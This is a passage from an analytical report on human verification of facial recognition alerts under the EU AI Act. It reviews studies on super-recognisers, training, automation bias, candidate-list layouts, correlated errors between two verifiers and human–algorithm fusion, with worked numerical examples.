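Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave seven of them the candidate-list test and a difficult test with pairs of pictures, and compared their scores with those of examiners and untrained people from earlier studies.

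| Group | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on candidate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 97% (up to 7 people) | 76% (up to 7 people) |
| Forensic examiners | 90% (27 people) | 69% (7 people) |
| Untrained people | 82% (32 people) | 46% (47 people) |

The super-recognisers clearly beat the untrained groups, but their lead over the examiners was not statistically significant on either test. The samples were too small to detect a moderate difference, so the two groups may still differ in ability. The examiners' 69% average comes from the same seven people White and colleagues tested in 2015, and their individual scores varied a lot. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average of examiners like them runs from about 53% to 85%.

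The two groups differ more clearly in the mistakes they make. Towler and colleagues also gave 37 super-recognisers and 16 examiners a proficiency test from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), with 20 pairs of pictures. The two groups were about equally accurate, but nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person. The examiners never made that mistake, though they had only 112 opportunities to, because each saw seven pairs of different people. Examiners also answered "inconclusive" in 9% of cases, which super-recognisers almost never did.

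A competent verifier is willing to say "I can't tell." Under the two-person rule that answer blocks the match, whereas a confident false confirmation can send police to the wrong person. Towler and colleagues consider super-recognisers well suited to reviewing the results of database searches, where further investigation can quickly expose a false match, but not to making decisions with permanent consequences. The same verification can fit both descriptions, depending on what police do next. A super-recogniser's readiness to say "same" does limited harm if police investigate further, but an examiner's caution is worth more if they go straight to an arrest.

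### What training adds

Many agencies don't require people who use face recognition to have any training in comparing faces, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). The AI Act will require verifiers to be trained, but a deployer could try to comply with a short course.

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses, nearly all of them from police, passport, border and security agencies. All eleven teach the anatomy of the face and tell trainees to compare it feature by feature. Fewer than half mention that the task is difficult. The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses, alongside control groups who took unrelated or ineffective ones:

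- Two online courses of about an hour, which 60 students took, did not improve accuracy.
- A half-day course did not improve it either. The 204 trainees worked for an Australian government agency and had seven years' experience on average.
- A three-day course for 32 British police officers and civilian staff produced a small gain on the Glasgow test. On pictures like those in real cases the trainees reached only 72%, and the control group 71%.

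After the half-day course, 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. A useless course may therefore do harm by making verifiers more confident in judgments that are no more accurate than before.

Later work is a little more encouraging. Carragher and Hancock say that courses lasting hours or days bring a benefit of about 6% at best, and sometimes none. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* describes one successful method, which teaches people to focus on the ears and on marks such as scars and moles. Examiners' ratings of these features predict the right answer better than their ratings of other features. The method improved novices' accuracy by 6%, which closed almost half of the gap between novices and examiners.

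But it also made people wrongly declare more pairs to be the same person, as Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) point out in *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*. A verifier's main job is to catch false matches, so a course that raises overall accuracy in this way could weaken the safeguard. In their own study, Hahn and colleagues looked at how 27 specialists use features. The specialists saw two different people and had to decide which of them appeared in a third, covered picture, which they could uncover one feature at a time. They often got it right after seeing one or two features, preferred the ears, and changed their choice when the two people's ears looked alike. Their task was easier than a verifier's in one respect, because one of the two people was always the right answer, whereas a verifier has to allow for the possibility that the right person isn't in the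 database.

Examiners, by contrast, spend a long time working beside experienced colleagues who tell them when they are wrong. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) names this mentoring as a likely reason for their skill, but nobody has shown that it is. People who are good at matching faces may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job, and researchers would have to follow trainees for years to separate the two explanations. Feedback helps in some experiments but not others, as those in *You shall not pass* (2020) illustrate.

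A half-day of training is enough to explain what the threshold does, why a large database produces lookalikes and when a picture is too poor to use. That covers much of what Article 14(4) requires verifiers to understand, so a short course may well be part of the "necessary" training. But completing the course isn't evidence that someone can compare faces.

### What professional bodies ask for

Forensic specialists already have detailed guidance. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which brings together agencies such as the FBI, London's Metropolitan Police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, recommends training in image science, automated systems, facial anatomy and law. Its method, morphological analysis, requires examiners to describe and compare features across the entire face using a standard list.

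FISWG makes this part of a sequence called ACE-V. The examiner analyses each picture, compares them, and evaluates how strongly the similarities and differences support a conclusion. A colleague then verifies the result. *Forensic Facial Comparison*, a 2021 review, recommends starting with a check developed by ENFSI that excludes pictures of insufficient quality.

ENFSI also runs the annual proficiency test mentioned above. Laboratories must take part in such tests to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories (*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, 2026).

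A proficiency test measures whether people get the right answer, at least on its 20 pairs, while a list of training topics shows only what they were taught. Towler and colleagues noted in 2019 that FISWG's guidelines cite no research showing that the recommended training works. Even accredited professionals interpret verification differently. In some laboratories the second person repeats the whole analysis without knowing the first result, while in others they only check the report's spelling and terminology.

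The AI Act does not make either body's guidance binding. A court could use that guidance to decide what competence is "necessary" when police rely on a match to arrest someone, but expecting every shop to employ forensic examiners would be unreasonable. The clause on reviewers' competence in the draft European standard may eventually give deployers more suitable guidance.

### Choosing verifiers by ability

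Because training does so little and people differ so much in ability, the most promising approach is to test candidates and appoint those who do well. In the candidate-list study, individual passport staff scored anywhere from 20% to 85%. In the Sydney tests, some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% where guessing would give 50%. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports that the people who did best with a face recognition system's help tended to be those who did well without it.

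Volunteers should still be tested, because people know little about their own ability to match faces. The test should resemble the job, since scores on different face-matching tests correlate only weakly, according to *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* (2025). Someone who excels with studio portraits may be mediocre with footage from a ceiling camera.

Luck strongly affects scores on a short test. Someone who is right 80% of the time in the long run would usually score between 68% and 92% on a test of 40 pairs. When people take a standard test twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.65 to 0.78, where 1 would mean that they ranked in the same order both times.

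Overall accuracy can also hide the most serious error, which is confirming a false match. In a test with equal numbers of true and false matches, a candidate who confirms every true match and a fifth of the false ones scores 90%. A police force should therefore set a separate limit for false confirmations. If it wants verifiers who confirm fewer than 10% of false matches, it could show each candidate 100 false matches and accept those who confirm at most four. Someone whose real rate is 10% would have about a 2% chance of passing. The force would also have to mix in true matches, because otherwise a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.

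The faces in the test should represent the people the system will search. Mueller and colleagues note that many experiments have found people to be worse at matching faces of an ethnicity other than their own. A verifier who scores well on white faces may therefore give much less protection to a black suspect. If the software also produces more false matches with black faces, the additional errors occur in the cases where the verifier is least able to catch them.

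In the candidate-list study, White and colleagues found the opposite effect in a comparison they had not planned. Participants were right for 52% of the non-white applicants and 48% of the white ones. This may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more faces from which to choose lookalikes for white applicants. A deployer can't predict from general research which group its own combination of software, database and staff will serve worst, so it has to measure this.

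### The authority to say no

The two-person rule formally gives every verifier a veto over the identification, but the veto is of little use to a verifier who has no time to look at the pictures, cannot see them properly or will suffer for using it.

Even the best verifiers need enough time. Examiners did no better than students when they could look at a pair of faces for only two seconds, but they did better when they had thirty. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites further experiments in which people more often failed to notice that two faces belonged to different people when they were under time pressure or late in a long session. In the ENFSI test, where examiners could follow their laboratory's usual procedures, they reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 pairs, or 26 minutes on each. At that pace, the 14 or 15 alerts from the crowd example would keep one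 examiner busy for more than six hours. That is feasible for recorded footage but too slow for checking a man as he walks through a station. A deployer using live cameras has to accept quicker and probably worse checks, or act on fewer alerts.

Verifiers also need the original images, because a cropped screenshot may leave out the scar or ear shape that would settle the matter. They should be able to look at other frames from the same footage, and they need the provider's figures on when the system tends to fail. The Act requires the provider to give those figures to the deployer, but no provision expressly requires the deployer to pass them on to each verifier. That duty follows from Articles 14(4)(a) and 26(2), because verifiers cannot take the system's limitations into account without knowing about them.

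*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) warns that pressure on police to solve cases and knowledge of other experts' decisions may bias people who match faces. The warning rests largely on research in other forensic fields, where such information has influenced experts' conclusions.

Suppose a sergeant confirms a match and hands it to a constable for the second check. The constable's rank alone does not disqualify her. The Act does not require the verifiers to be equals, and a rule against junior verifiers would exclude many capable people. But the sergeant may also write the constable's appraisal and decide her shifts, which could discourage her from disagreeing. Agreeing is easier still if she has to justify a rejection in writing but can confirm with one click.

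Whether a constable has the "necessary" authority to verify a match should depend on what happens after she rejects it. If the sergeant can pass the match to a colleague more willing to confirm it, her rejection has no effect, and a court could reasonably hold that she never had the authority to verify anything. She has that authority if she answers before any discussion and her rejection stands, as recommended earlier, and if someone outside her chain of command handles disputes. A force could test this by showing constables the same false matches with and without a superior's confirmation attached. If they accept more of them with the confirmation, their decisions depend partly on rank.

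Private deployers have a similar problem. A shop may send its matches to a security company's control room, whose staff do not answer to the shop manager. But the shop can cancel the contract, and a control room that rejects many matches may look slow or unhelpful to its customer. The contract should therefore not reward the company for confirming matches.

### A specification for the role

The following specification would suit a police force that uses matches from recorded footage to decide whom to investigate or arrest. The exact numbers in the right-hand column are judgments, because no experiment has established where the limits should be.

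| Part of the role | What the AI Act requires | What only evidence or good practice supports |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing faces | "Necessary competence", with no minimum score | A test with at least 100 true and 100 false matches from realistic footage, a separate limit for false confirmations, and a new test every year |
| Different ethnic groups | No specific requirement for verifiers | Separate results for each large group in the population that the system searches |
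| Understanding the system | Ability to understand its limitations and interpret its output | Knowledge of how often people make mistakes, as well as the software |
| Training | "Necessary training", with no set length or content | Several months beside a proven verifier, with feedback on cases where the answer is known |
| Time | "Necessary support", which arguably includes enough time | At least 30 seconds for each pair, no upper limit, and breaks during long sessions |
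| Pictures | No explicit rule, but nobody can verify a match without seeing them | The original files and other frames from the same footage |
| Doubtful cases | No action unless two people confirm | An "inconclusive" answer that blocks the match |
| Rejecting a match | "Necessary authority" and the ability to override the output | A rejection that superiors cannot reverse or pass to someone else without new information |

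A small shop could not build a test like this for its two guards, but it could pay outside verifiers who have already passed one. The Act's word "necessary" can also be read to require less where less is at stake, so a guard who is only allowed to ask a customer to leave might not need an examiner's skill. But if the shop intends to pass the name to the police, a wrongly identified customer can face consequences as serious as in any police search, and the shop should choose its verifiers accordingly.

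## Does seeing the system's answer distort the human check?

Verifiers usually know that the system has reported a match before they look at the pictures. In experiments, this knowledge makes people more likely to say that two faces belong to the same person, including when they don't. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because people still follow a system's wrong answers after researchers have told them how often it makes mistakes.

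### What a label does to a judgment

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. A control group saw only the faces. The other volunteers also saw a label with each pair, "same person" or "different people". The researchers told some of them that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a human. Each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were no better than chance.

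Volunteers wrongly matched 25% of the pairs that showed two different people when the label said "same person", 17% when it said "different people" and 19% when there was no label. The labels also affected their answers on pairs that showed one person. Volunteers correctly matched 72% of these with the label "same person", 66% with "different people" and 70% without a label.

The labels might have made people worse at telling faces apart, or only readier to say "same". Howard and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory. If *a* is the share of true matches that someone accepts, *q* is the share of false ones, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve, then

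sensitivity = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*q*)

criterion = −½ (*z*(*a*) + *z*(*q*)).

Sensitivity measures how well someone distinguishes true matches from false ones, and the criterion measures how much resemblance they demand before accepting a match. Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference within the margin of error. The criterion was clearly lower with "same person", at 0.05 against 0.27, so volunteers demanded less resemblance before accepting a match.

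More volunteers distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's (18% against 8%), but human and computer labels influenced them equally. Seeing a colleague's answer may therefore distort a check as much as seeing the system's.

A verifier who checks alerts only sees the equivalent of the "same person" label, so the most relevant comparison is between 25% with that label and 19% without it. Their margins of error overlap slightly. In the earlier example, the crowd of 100,000 produced about 4.5 true and 10 false alerts. People as accurate as these volunteers would confirm about 3.2 of the true alerts with or without the label, but 2.5 of the false ones with it and 1.9 without it. About 56% of the confirmed alerts would then be right with the label and 62% without it, compared with 31% if nobody checked. On these figures, the bias cancels only a small part of the benefit of checking.

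### Accepting errors and overturning correct answers

Howard and colleagues designed their labels to be useless, but real systems are more accurate than most people, so following them usually improves a person's average score. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, tested people with a simulated system that gave a real system's answers with a few added errors. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes a later, similar experiment that used a face-matching test from Glasgow. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, chose harder pairs of faces and showed each pair for two, five or ten seconds.

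| Experiment | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of facial comparison expertise, 101 people | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Glasgow test, 160 people | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Pairs shown for 2 to 10 seconds, 129 people | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

People who see the system's answer can make mistakes by accepting its errors or by overturning its correct answers. In the Glasgow experiment, each participant judged 40 pairs with the system's help, and the system was wrong on two of them. The published averages imply that participants corrected about 1.1 of the two errors and overturned about 2.6 of the 38 correct answers, so they made about 3.5 mistakes, compared with two for the system alone. Roughly three-quarters of their mistakes came from overturning correct answers.

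The system's errors still made participants less accurate. They got 78% of difficult pairs right without help, but only 56% of the same pairs right when the screen showed the system's wrong answer. Participants also often failed to correct the system when Carragher and Hancock limited its errors to easy pairs, which more than 89% of people get right by themselves.

Mueller and colleagues showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs, only 16 of which contained two different people, together with the output of a real system that made no errors on this set. Participants knew that the system was more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Nobody scored 100%, although they could have done so by copying the system's answers.

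People who check a system's answers therefore intervene quite often rather than simply rubber-stamping them, but many of their interventions are mistaken. A verifier who accepts a false match may send police to an innocent person, while one who overturns a true match may let a suspect go.

### Is it enough to know about the bias?

Participants in the Glasgow experiment knew the system was right 95% of the time, and those working under time pressure knew theirs was right 92.3% of the time. Both groups still abandoned correct answers when the system was wrong.

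Telling people to ignore the system doesn't solve the problem either. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which the system's labels influenced even participants who were told to ignore the system. After a series of correct labels, participants also relied more on the system and made more mistakes once wrong labels appeared.

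In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues gave 94 people the answers of a system that was right about 93% of the time. They told participants that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. Performance did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In all three, participants did worse on the pairs the system got wrong than people generally did without help.

Distrusting the system seems to help people catch its errors, but they also gain less from using it. In the Glasgow experiment, the 30 people who said they did not trust the system correctly judged 67% of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 53% for the 130 who trusted it. But their median improvement from using the system was 6.25 percentage points, compared with 10 for the others. A warning may similarly make verifiers more reluctant to accept any match without making them better at recognising the false ones.

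These experiments tested brief instructions and existing attitudes, not a thorough course on automation bias, so training might achieve more. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes. Police verifiers may take more care, though they may also have more alerts to check. A provider could plausibly satisfy Article 14(4)(b) with clear instructions and an on-screen warning, but these results give little reason to expect verifiers would then catch many more false matches.

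### Rare errors on difficult faces

A human check works best if people and systems make different mistakes, but to some extent they make the same ones. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* cites earlier evidence that both are more likely to err on the same pairs of faces. Mueller and colleagues asked a further 111 people to rate how similar the faces in each pair were. For pairs that showed one person, the correlation between these ratings and the system's scores was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study included too few pairs of different people to support a firm conclusion about false matches.

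Human verifiers and software make some of the same mistakes, but far from all. Kokje and colleagues mention that even good systems sometimes match people of different sexes, a mistake that a verifier should notice at once. But if the software rates two brothers as similar, they will probably look alike to the verifier too.

False matches may also be harder to notice when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, who found that people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half when only 10% were. Kokje and colleagues tested 78 people who had a system's help and found no significant loss of accuracy when mismatches became rare, although people became more inclined to say "match". When mismatches were rare, each block of 40 pairs contained only two or four of them, so the researchers could easily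 have missed an effect.

This matters more as systems improve. In the crowd example, more than two-thirds of the alerts are false, so verifiers would soon learn to be suspicious. If only one alert in a hundred were false, a verifier might confirm correct matches for weeks before she had to reject a false one.

### Picking a face from a list of fifty

The experiments so far asked people to judge one pair at a time. People given a candidate list can also pick out an innocent person whom the software ranked only thirtieth.

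Italian police have a system that compares a picture with more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) simulated its use with 180 untrained people in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. Each participant searched ten lists of 50 faces for a target, which appeared in only five of them. Participants had five seconds to memorise the target beforehand, but could also click on any candidate to see it beside the target.

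When the target was not in the list, participants wrongly identified someone in 28% of cases if they saw the faces in a grid, 41% if they saw four at a time, and 40% if they saw one at a time. Only the difference between the grid and the four-face display was statistically significant. Italian officers have this choice, since their system lets them view either eight or four candidates at once.

When the list included the target, participants using the grid found it in about 63% of cases and picked somebody else in about 15%. With four faces at a time, they found it in about 55% and picked somebody else in about 22%. If the wanted person were in the database in half of all searches, about 59% of the resulting identifications would be right with the grid and about 47% with the four-face display, neither of which is high enough to justify an arrest.

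The similarity percentages had no significant effect overall, and telling people to ignore them did not help. When participants saw one face at a time, false identifications rose from 24% without percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% when participants were also told to ignore them. A real increase would be worrying, but each of these groups had only 20 people, and the corresponding statistical test was not significant.

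The case for the grid is not settled either. Naser and colleagues cite two sets of experiments by Megreya and Burton, who compared a display of ten candidates with single pairs. False identifications were about equally common in one set (23% and 22%), but much more common with ten candidates in the other (37% and 15%). Naser and colleagues' own experiment also relied partly on memory, whereas a verifier normally has both pictures in front of her, and many of the faces in their lists were computer-generated. A police force shouldn't choose a layout on this evidence alone.

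### Does a more accurate machine make the check harmful?

In all three experiments in the table, the system alone did better than people who used it. Carragher and Hancock call the human operator "a limiting factor" in this kind of team. This suggests that removing the human would improve the result, and that the case for doing so gets stronger as systems improve.

But average accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard against false matches, because it treats losing a true match and accepting a false one as equally bad. In these tests, people could also create a false match by changing the system's correct "different" to "same". A verifier who checks alerts sees only the matches the system has reported and can only confirm or reject them, so she can't add false ones. Her check removes some false matches but also some true ones.

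If a system raises *T* true and *F* false alerts, and a verifier confirms a share *a* of the true ones and *q* of the false ones, her check removes (1 − *q*)*F* false alerts and loses (1 − *a*)*T* true ones. With the earlier assumptions of *a* = 95% and *q* = 20%, she would remove 8 of the 10 false alerts in the crowd and lose about 0.2 of the 4.5 true ones. She would remove about 36 false alerts for every true one she lost.

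If the system wrongly flagged only 1 in 10 million passers-by instead of 1 in 10,000, the crowd would produce one false alert per hundred such days, and the same verifier would wrongly dismiss about 28 true alerts for every false one she removed. If the system were looking for abducted children, her check could do more harm than good. The objection is weak for the system in the example but would be serious for a nearly perfect one. It also doesn't address the separate argument that a person should decide what to do about a match.

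Deployers may wrongly think their system is nearly perfect. The best systems exceed 99.9% accuracy in official tests with high-quality pictures, but *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* warns against comparing that figure with people's scores in experiments. Many official tests compare every face with every other, so most pairs of different people look nothing alike, while researchers deliberately choose difficult pairs when they test people. A search of a large database also produces difficult pairs, because it turns up lookalikes.

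Even a good system is more likely to be wrong when a score is close to the threshold. Kokje and colleagues suggest that systems could refer only these uncertain cases to people. This would save time and avoid many wrongly rejected matches, but the two-person rule also applies to clear cases.

### Can a human check make a bad tool respectable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Because people often can't, he thinks the policies create a false sense of security, make flawed tools look legitimate, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm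 at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Their case would then go to public review before they could adopt the tool.

The crowd example shows how this could happen. Suppose a police force that is exempt from the two-person rule lowers its system's threshold because an officer will check the alerts anyway. The system now raises 100 false alerts instead of 10. If the officer wrongly confirms 20% of them, that leaves 20 false matches, twice as many as the old threshold would have produced with no human check. The lower threshold can add at most half a true alert on average, because only five people in the crowd are on the watchlist and the system already detected an average of 4.5 of them.

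Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on human oversight alone, since it also sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and prohibits most live use by police. The human check is also more than a formality, because Howard and colleagues' volunteers rejected three-quarters of the false matches labelled "same person". If legislators repealed the two-person rule without restricting the systems themselves, police could use the same flawed tools with fewer checks.

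These replies support keeping human checks, but they don't provide the evidence Green demands. Even the rules on the fundamental rights impact assessment don't require authorities to measure how many false matches their verifiers catch. Without that figure, neither the authority nor the public can tell whether the check makes up for the system's errors.

### Changing how verifiers work

Having verifiers judge the faces before they see the system's answer wasn't enough to prevent distortion in a study by Hua and colleagues. In 138 of 774 judgments (18%) on pairs where the system was wrong, participants first gave the right answer and then switched to the system's wrong one. They switched in 33% of cases where they had been guessing, but in 7% of those where they had felt certain.

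Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared immediate advice with advice that people saw only on request or only after they had disagreed with the system. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People were less likely to follow the system once they had committed to a different answer, so they also rejected more of its correct advice.

A deployer could apply this order more strictly by making a rejection final. If a verifier says "different" or "can't tell" before she sees the score, the match stays blocked. If she says "same", she may still withdraw her confirmation after seeing a low score. This prevents a high score from leading her to accept a false match. It also blocks some true matches that she would have accepted after seeing the score, though police can still look for the suspect in other ways.

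Even if the score is hidden, the verifier knows the system has reported a match, because otherwise nobody would have asked her to look. The system's earlier answers can also influence her, even when she doesn't know its answer for the current pair. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, participants judged every pair before seeing the system's output for it. Those who then saw only "match" or "mismatch" quickly became more inclined to say "same" in their unaided judgments of later pairs, presumably because nearly all the previous answers had been "match".

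Planting false matches, as an inspector could do to measure verifiers' mistakes, might also reduce both problems. Suppose 9 of a police force's 900 matches are false. Adding 100 known false matches raises the share of false matches that verifiers see from 1% to about 11%, which gives them a reason to expect some. The evidence that this would improve their judgment is indirect. It comes from experiments on the effect of mismatch frequency, and their results conflict. The force should use photographs of volunteers for the planted matches and ensure that nobody can act on them.

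Giving verifiers more time is worthwhile but seems unlikely to remove the bias. With the system's help, participants in Hua and colleagues' study scored 77.6% when they saw the faces for two seconds and 79.8% when they saw them for ten. On pairs where the system was wrong, its answer reduced their accuracy by a relative 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten. That difference was not statistically significant, but each condition included only two such pairs. The faces had also disappeared before participants saw the system's answer. A verifier who can look at the pictures again may resolve a disagreement with the system better, so the software should keep the pictures on the screen.

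How the system presents its answer matters too. Mueller and colleagues recommend showing similarity scores, because people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more biased towards "match" and changed their confidence as much when the system was close to its threshold as when it was not. When Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people both a score and a label, average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but only because people followed the system's correct answers more often. They did not catch more of its errors, and they felt more certain.

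The difference may arise because people have to interpret a bare score themselves but see a score next to a label as support for the label. So if verifiers need to see the score, the software should show it after they give their first answer, with the threshold and without the word "match". A deployer can test this with its own planted cases by showing the score to half of its verifiers and comparing how many false matches each group accepts.

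## Does a second verifier reduce mistakes?

A second verifier helps if she rejects false matches that the first one accepted. How often she does so depends on how well she compares faces and how often the two make the same mistakes. If both accepted the same false matches, the second check would not catch any of them.

### What happens when both must agree

Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms a false match with probability *p*. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm it with probability *p*². In practice their mistakes tend to coincide, and the correlation *r* measures how strongly. It is 0 if one verifier's mistake is no help in predicting the other's, and 1 if they always make the same ones. For yes-or-no answers,

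*r* = (P(both) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

and rearranging this gives

P(both) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The formula also applies to a second verifier who copies the first one's answer in a share *r* of cases and judges independently in the rest. The chance that both wrongly confirm a false match is again *p*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*). A correlation of 0.25 therefore raises this chance as much as copying the first verifier's answer a quarter of the time.

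We take plausible error rates from a 2026 experiment by Carragher and Hancock, in which 113 online volunteers compared 80 pairs of photographs, half of them showing two different people. On their first attempt, the volunteers accepted 85.0% of the pairs that showed the same person and 21.3% of the pairs that showed different people. The table applies these rates to the earlier crowd, where a live camera raised about 4.5 true and 10 false alerts. We assume that *r* is the same for true and false matches.

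| Check | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Confirmed alerts (true / false) | Share of confirmed alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 21.3% | 85% | 3.8 / 2.1 | 64% |
| Two, *r* = 0 | 4.5% | 72% | 3.3 / 0.5 | 88% |
| Two, *r* = 0.25 | 8.7% | 75% | 3.4 / 0.9 | 80% |
| Two, *r* = 0.5 | 12.9% | 79% | 3.5 / 1.3 | 73% |

The second verifier clearly improves the result, but less than the first does. At *r* = 0.25, the first verifier removes almost twelve false alerts for every true one she loses, while the second removes about three. The second check is still worthwhile if a false match can get someone detained.

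In the signal detection model from the previous section, two verifiers confirm more true matches than one cautious verifier with the same rate of false confirmations. If a police force told a single person with the volunteers' sensitivity to confirm only when she was very sure, she could get her false confirmations down to 8.7%, but she would then confirm only about 68% of true matches, compared with 75% for the pair. At *r* = 0.5, the pair would confirm 79% and the single verifier 76%, a difference that hardly justifies paying a second person.

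### Why separate verifiers still make the same mistakes

Verifiers who never speak to each other can still make correlated mistakes, because some pairs of faces are harder to tell apart than others. Suppose that three-quarters of false matches each fool 10% of people and the other quarter each fool 55%. The average false match then fools about 21% of people. Two people picked at random would both accept 8.3% of false matches, compared with 4.5% if their mistakes were independent. The correlation between their mistakes, *r*, would be about 0.23. Roughly nine in ten of the false matches that both accepted would come from the harder quarter.

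This is a particular problem for alerts, because searching a large database tends to turn up lookalikes. If all the false matches were equally hard, *r* would fall, but *p* might be far higher than 21%.

Carragher and Hancock's data give only a hint of the value of *r*. Their volunteers rated each pair from 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same"), and two people's ratings correlated at about 0.54. This figure covers true and false pairs together, so it is not *r*. Two people whose mistakes were independent would still give similar answers, because both would usually say "same" to true pairs and "different" to false ones. At the volunteers' error rates, the yes-or-no answers of two such people would correlate at about 0.41. If we treated the ratings as yes-or-no answers, 0.54 would imply an *r* of a little over 0.2. But that estimate is very rough, because a six-point rating carries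 more information than a yes or a no.

A police force can measure *r* for its own staff by planting false matches. If it plants 200 and two verifiers each accept 40, including 16 that both accept, then *p* is 20%, P(both) is 8% and *r* is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.25. The force needs *r* as well as each verifier's error rate to tell how well the pair works.

### Two people, or one person twice

Carragher and Hancock were mainly interested in the effect of averaging several ratings of the same pair of faces. The volunteers did the whole test three times, so the researchers could combine either different people's ratings or one person's repeated ratings.

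| Ratings averaged | Different people | The same person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Two | 84.9% | 82.8% |
| Three | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Combining one person's repeated answers helped because people are inconsistent. Over three rounds, volunteers changed their minds at least once on 36% of the false pairs. But the same person's ratings correlated more strongly (0.68 to 0.75) than two people's did, so combining them helped less. Waiting a week between rounds, as 83 other volunteers did, made no significant difference. A shop with one guard on duty therefore can't get the same benefit as a second guard would provide by having him check again later.

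Experts are inconsistent too. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 fingerprint examiners some of the same comparisons again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications, and most of the decisions they changed became "inconclusive".

Averaging two people's ratings differs from the two-person rule. If one person rates a pair of faces 6 and another rates it 2, the average is 4, which counts as "same" even though the second person thinks the faces show different people. Under the AI Act's rule, no one could act on that match, because the second person did not confirm it.

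Averaging also improved decisions on true pairs more than on false ones. Combining three people's ratings raised the share of true pairs judged correctly from 85.0% to 95.2%, but lowered the share of false pairs wrongly accepted only from 21.3% to 18.3%. The experiment's design partly explains this difference, because volunteers became readier to say "same" as the session went on and the groups included answers from later rounds. Among volunteers who spread the rounds over three weeks, false acceptances fell further, from 22.7% to 15.2%.

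When two people give yes-or-no answers and a coin toss settles their disagreements, they are no more accurate on average than one person. Combining their answers changes nothing when they agree, and leaves a deadlock when they don't. The two-person rule treats every deadlock as a no, which prevents some false matches but also rejects some true ones. An experiment on averaging can't measure how large that benefit is for real alerts. The volunteers were also untrained, and they compared fairly good photographs.

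### Would one person and an algorithm do better?

Software can combine a person's rating with an algorithm's score just as it combines two people's ratings. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that combining one forensic examiner's ratings with the scores of the best algorithm they tested was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. That algorithm dated from 2017, and later ones are much better.

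*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips et al., 2025) used data from experts and non-experts to work out when combining two people's judgments, or a person's with an algorithm's, improves accuracy. The benefit grows as the partners' accuracy gets closer. Some people who are substantially less accurate than the algorithm can still improve the joint result. Combining the algorithm with only the people likely to help was more accurate than using the algorithm alone or combining it with everybody.

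The fusion results are consistent with the finding that people who see an algorithm's answer often do worse than the algorithm alone. In these studies, the person judges the faces independently and a formula combines her judgment with the algorithm's score, so she cannot overrule a correct score or defer to a wrong one.

The experiments on fusion don't show that the EU should have required one verifier and a formula for combining that person's rating with the algorithm's score. They used pairs of faces that the algorithm had not selected, whereas a verifier of alerts sees only pairs that the algorithm has already scored above its threshold. Every false alert is therefore a mistake by the algorithm. Its score can still help if it is just above the threshold, because a formula could then give more weight to a doubtful human rating. If a false alert has a high score, adding that score to the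 human's judgement makes the error worse. A second verifier at least offers a judgement that played no part in selecting the case.

Carragher and Hancock note that combining the independent decisions of different algorithms also improves accuracy. An algorithm from a different company might therefore be useful for filtering out some alerts before anyone looks at them, but it could not replace either human verifier.

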